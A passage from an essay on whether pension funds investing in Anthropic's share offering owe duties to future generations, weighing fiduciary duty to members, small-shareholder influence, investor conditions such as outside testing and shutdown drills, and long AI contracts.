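A fund that ignored Jonas's review would almost certainly face no penalty. No court or regulator is known to have enforced Principle 25 against an investor, and such enforcement would be surprising because no government has adopted the Maastricht Principles.

But the UN Guiding Principles aren't legally binding either, and many investors still apply them. Jonas also doesn't need Principle 25, because he can rely on the broad reading of "potential impacts" in the UN text. If the fund has promised its members that it follows the UN text, it should keep that promise whether or not anyone can sue. Still, without enforcement, a fund under pressure to produce returns will find Jonas's extra questions easy to drop.

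### The duty to members

A more serious difficulty is that a pension fund's directors must act in the interests of its members, whose money they manage. A fund that put 1 billion kroner into Anthropic's offering had gained about 170 million by the end of the first day. A member of a fund that stayed out could reasonably ask why she should accept a smaller pension to protect people who haven't been born yet.

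A duty to the fund's future members does not give it a duty to future generations as a whole. Someone born in Copenhagen in 2050 may join the fund in 2075, and the fund should already be thinking about her. But even if a million people born this century eventually joined, they would make up only about one in 10,000 of the more than ten billion people expected to be born by 2100.

Another common answer is that a catastrophe would ruin the members as well. This is true of extinction and collapse, especially for very large funds. Norway's oil fund owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it can't escape a global disaster by moving its money elsewhere. But the argument fails for the harms where the unborn matter most, such as a permanent tyranny, because the stock market could still thrive and funds could still pay every pension in full.

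A better reply is that the duty to members has never permitted a fund to do whatever is profitable. A fund can't finance forced labour, however good the returns. European Union rules require occupational pension funds to invest in their members' best long-term interests, but allow them to consider the long-term effects of investments on environmental, social and governance factors. A fund can therefore ask Jonas's questions without breaking its duty. Refusing a very profitable investment because of the answers is harder to justify, so the directors would be wise to adopt a written policy before they face that choice.

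### The small shareholder

If the fund had bought a million shares in the offering, Anthropic would still have trained the same models on the same dates. The fund would have paid $83 million, less than a tenth of one percent of what Anthropic raised that week. The jump in price on the first day suggests that other investors would gladly have bought those shares instead.

This is a good argument against expecting much from one fund's refusal, but it doesn't show that the fund has no responsibility. Under the UN's approach, responsibility depends on how a business is connected to a harm, and doesn't require proof that its withdrawal would prevent the harm. Similarly, a bank that handles stolen money can't defend itself by saying that another bank would have taken it. The Dutch Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Urgenda* when it rejected the government's argument that its share of emissions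 was too small to matter.

Even if every Class A holder outside the founders voted the same way, they would still lose to the Class F share, so the usual advice to small shareholders to act together won't win them a vote here. They may have more influence over whether the company can raise new money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and the cash it had before the sale at $131 billion. The two share sales brought in about $118 billion more. That leaves a gap of around $550 billion, which the company will have to fill from revenue, loans or new shares.

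If Anthropic seeks more money from investors, a group of large pension funds could publish their conditions beforehand. They could require, for example, outside testing, yearly shutdown drills and an end date in every contract. Anthropic might find the money elsewhere, as it could have done in November, but it would have to reject the conditions publicly. Setting conditions before paying is also usually more effective than complaining afterward.

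### Whether the rights of living people are enough

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still see no need for Jonas, on the grounds that the worst dangers threaten people who are already alive and whose rights nobody disputes. A toddler in 2026 will be in her mid-fifties in 2080 and will want food, medical care and a government she can remove, just as Sara will. Basson and colleagues write of the "overlapping interests" of children and future generations, and observe that children will live nearly their whole lives with the consequences of decisions they could hardly influence. On the toddler's behalf, Mette can demand outside testing, shutdown drills and fixed-term contracts without first solving the non-identity problem or defending a legal claim that most governments haven't accepted.

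For most of the fund's holdings, and for the risk of extinction from Anthropic's models, the sceptic is right. A fund that has never reviewed its AI companies for harm to living people should spend its first year's budget on that review, not on harm to people in the 22nd century.

But the toddler can't stand in for Sara in every case. The toddler will be 24 or 25 in 2050, and may vote to give an AI system permanent power. If she does, Mette can no longer object on her behalf. She might also benefit from an arrangement that leaves her grandchildren helpless. And in a small country, the people alive when a tyranny begins may be too few for the fund to put it near the top of its list, even if many times that number will be born under it.

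Suppose a government signs a 99-year contract in 2027 for an AI system that runs its courts, with no right to cancel. Everyone who signs it, and nearly everyone else alive at the time, will be dead before it ends in 2126. Reviewers who considered only living people would treat the 99-year contract as no different from a permanent one, and might not object to either if the public approved. But someone born in 2100 could have a say in her own courts from the age of 26 under the 99-year contract, and would never have one under a permanent contract.
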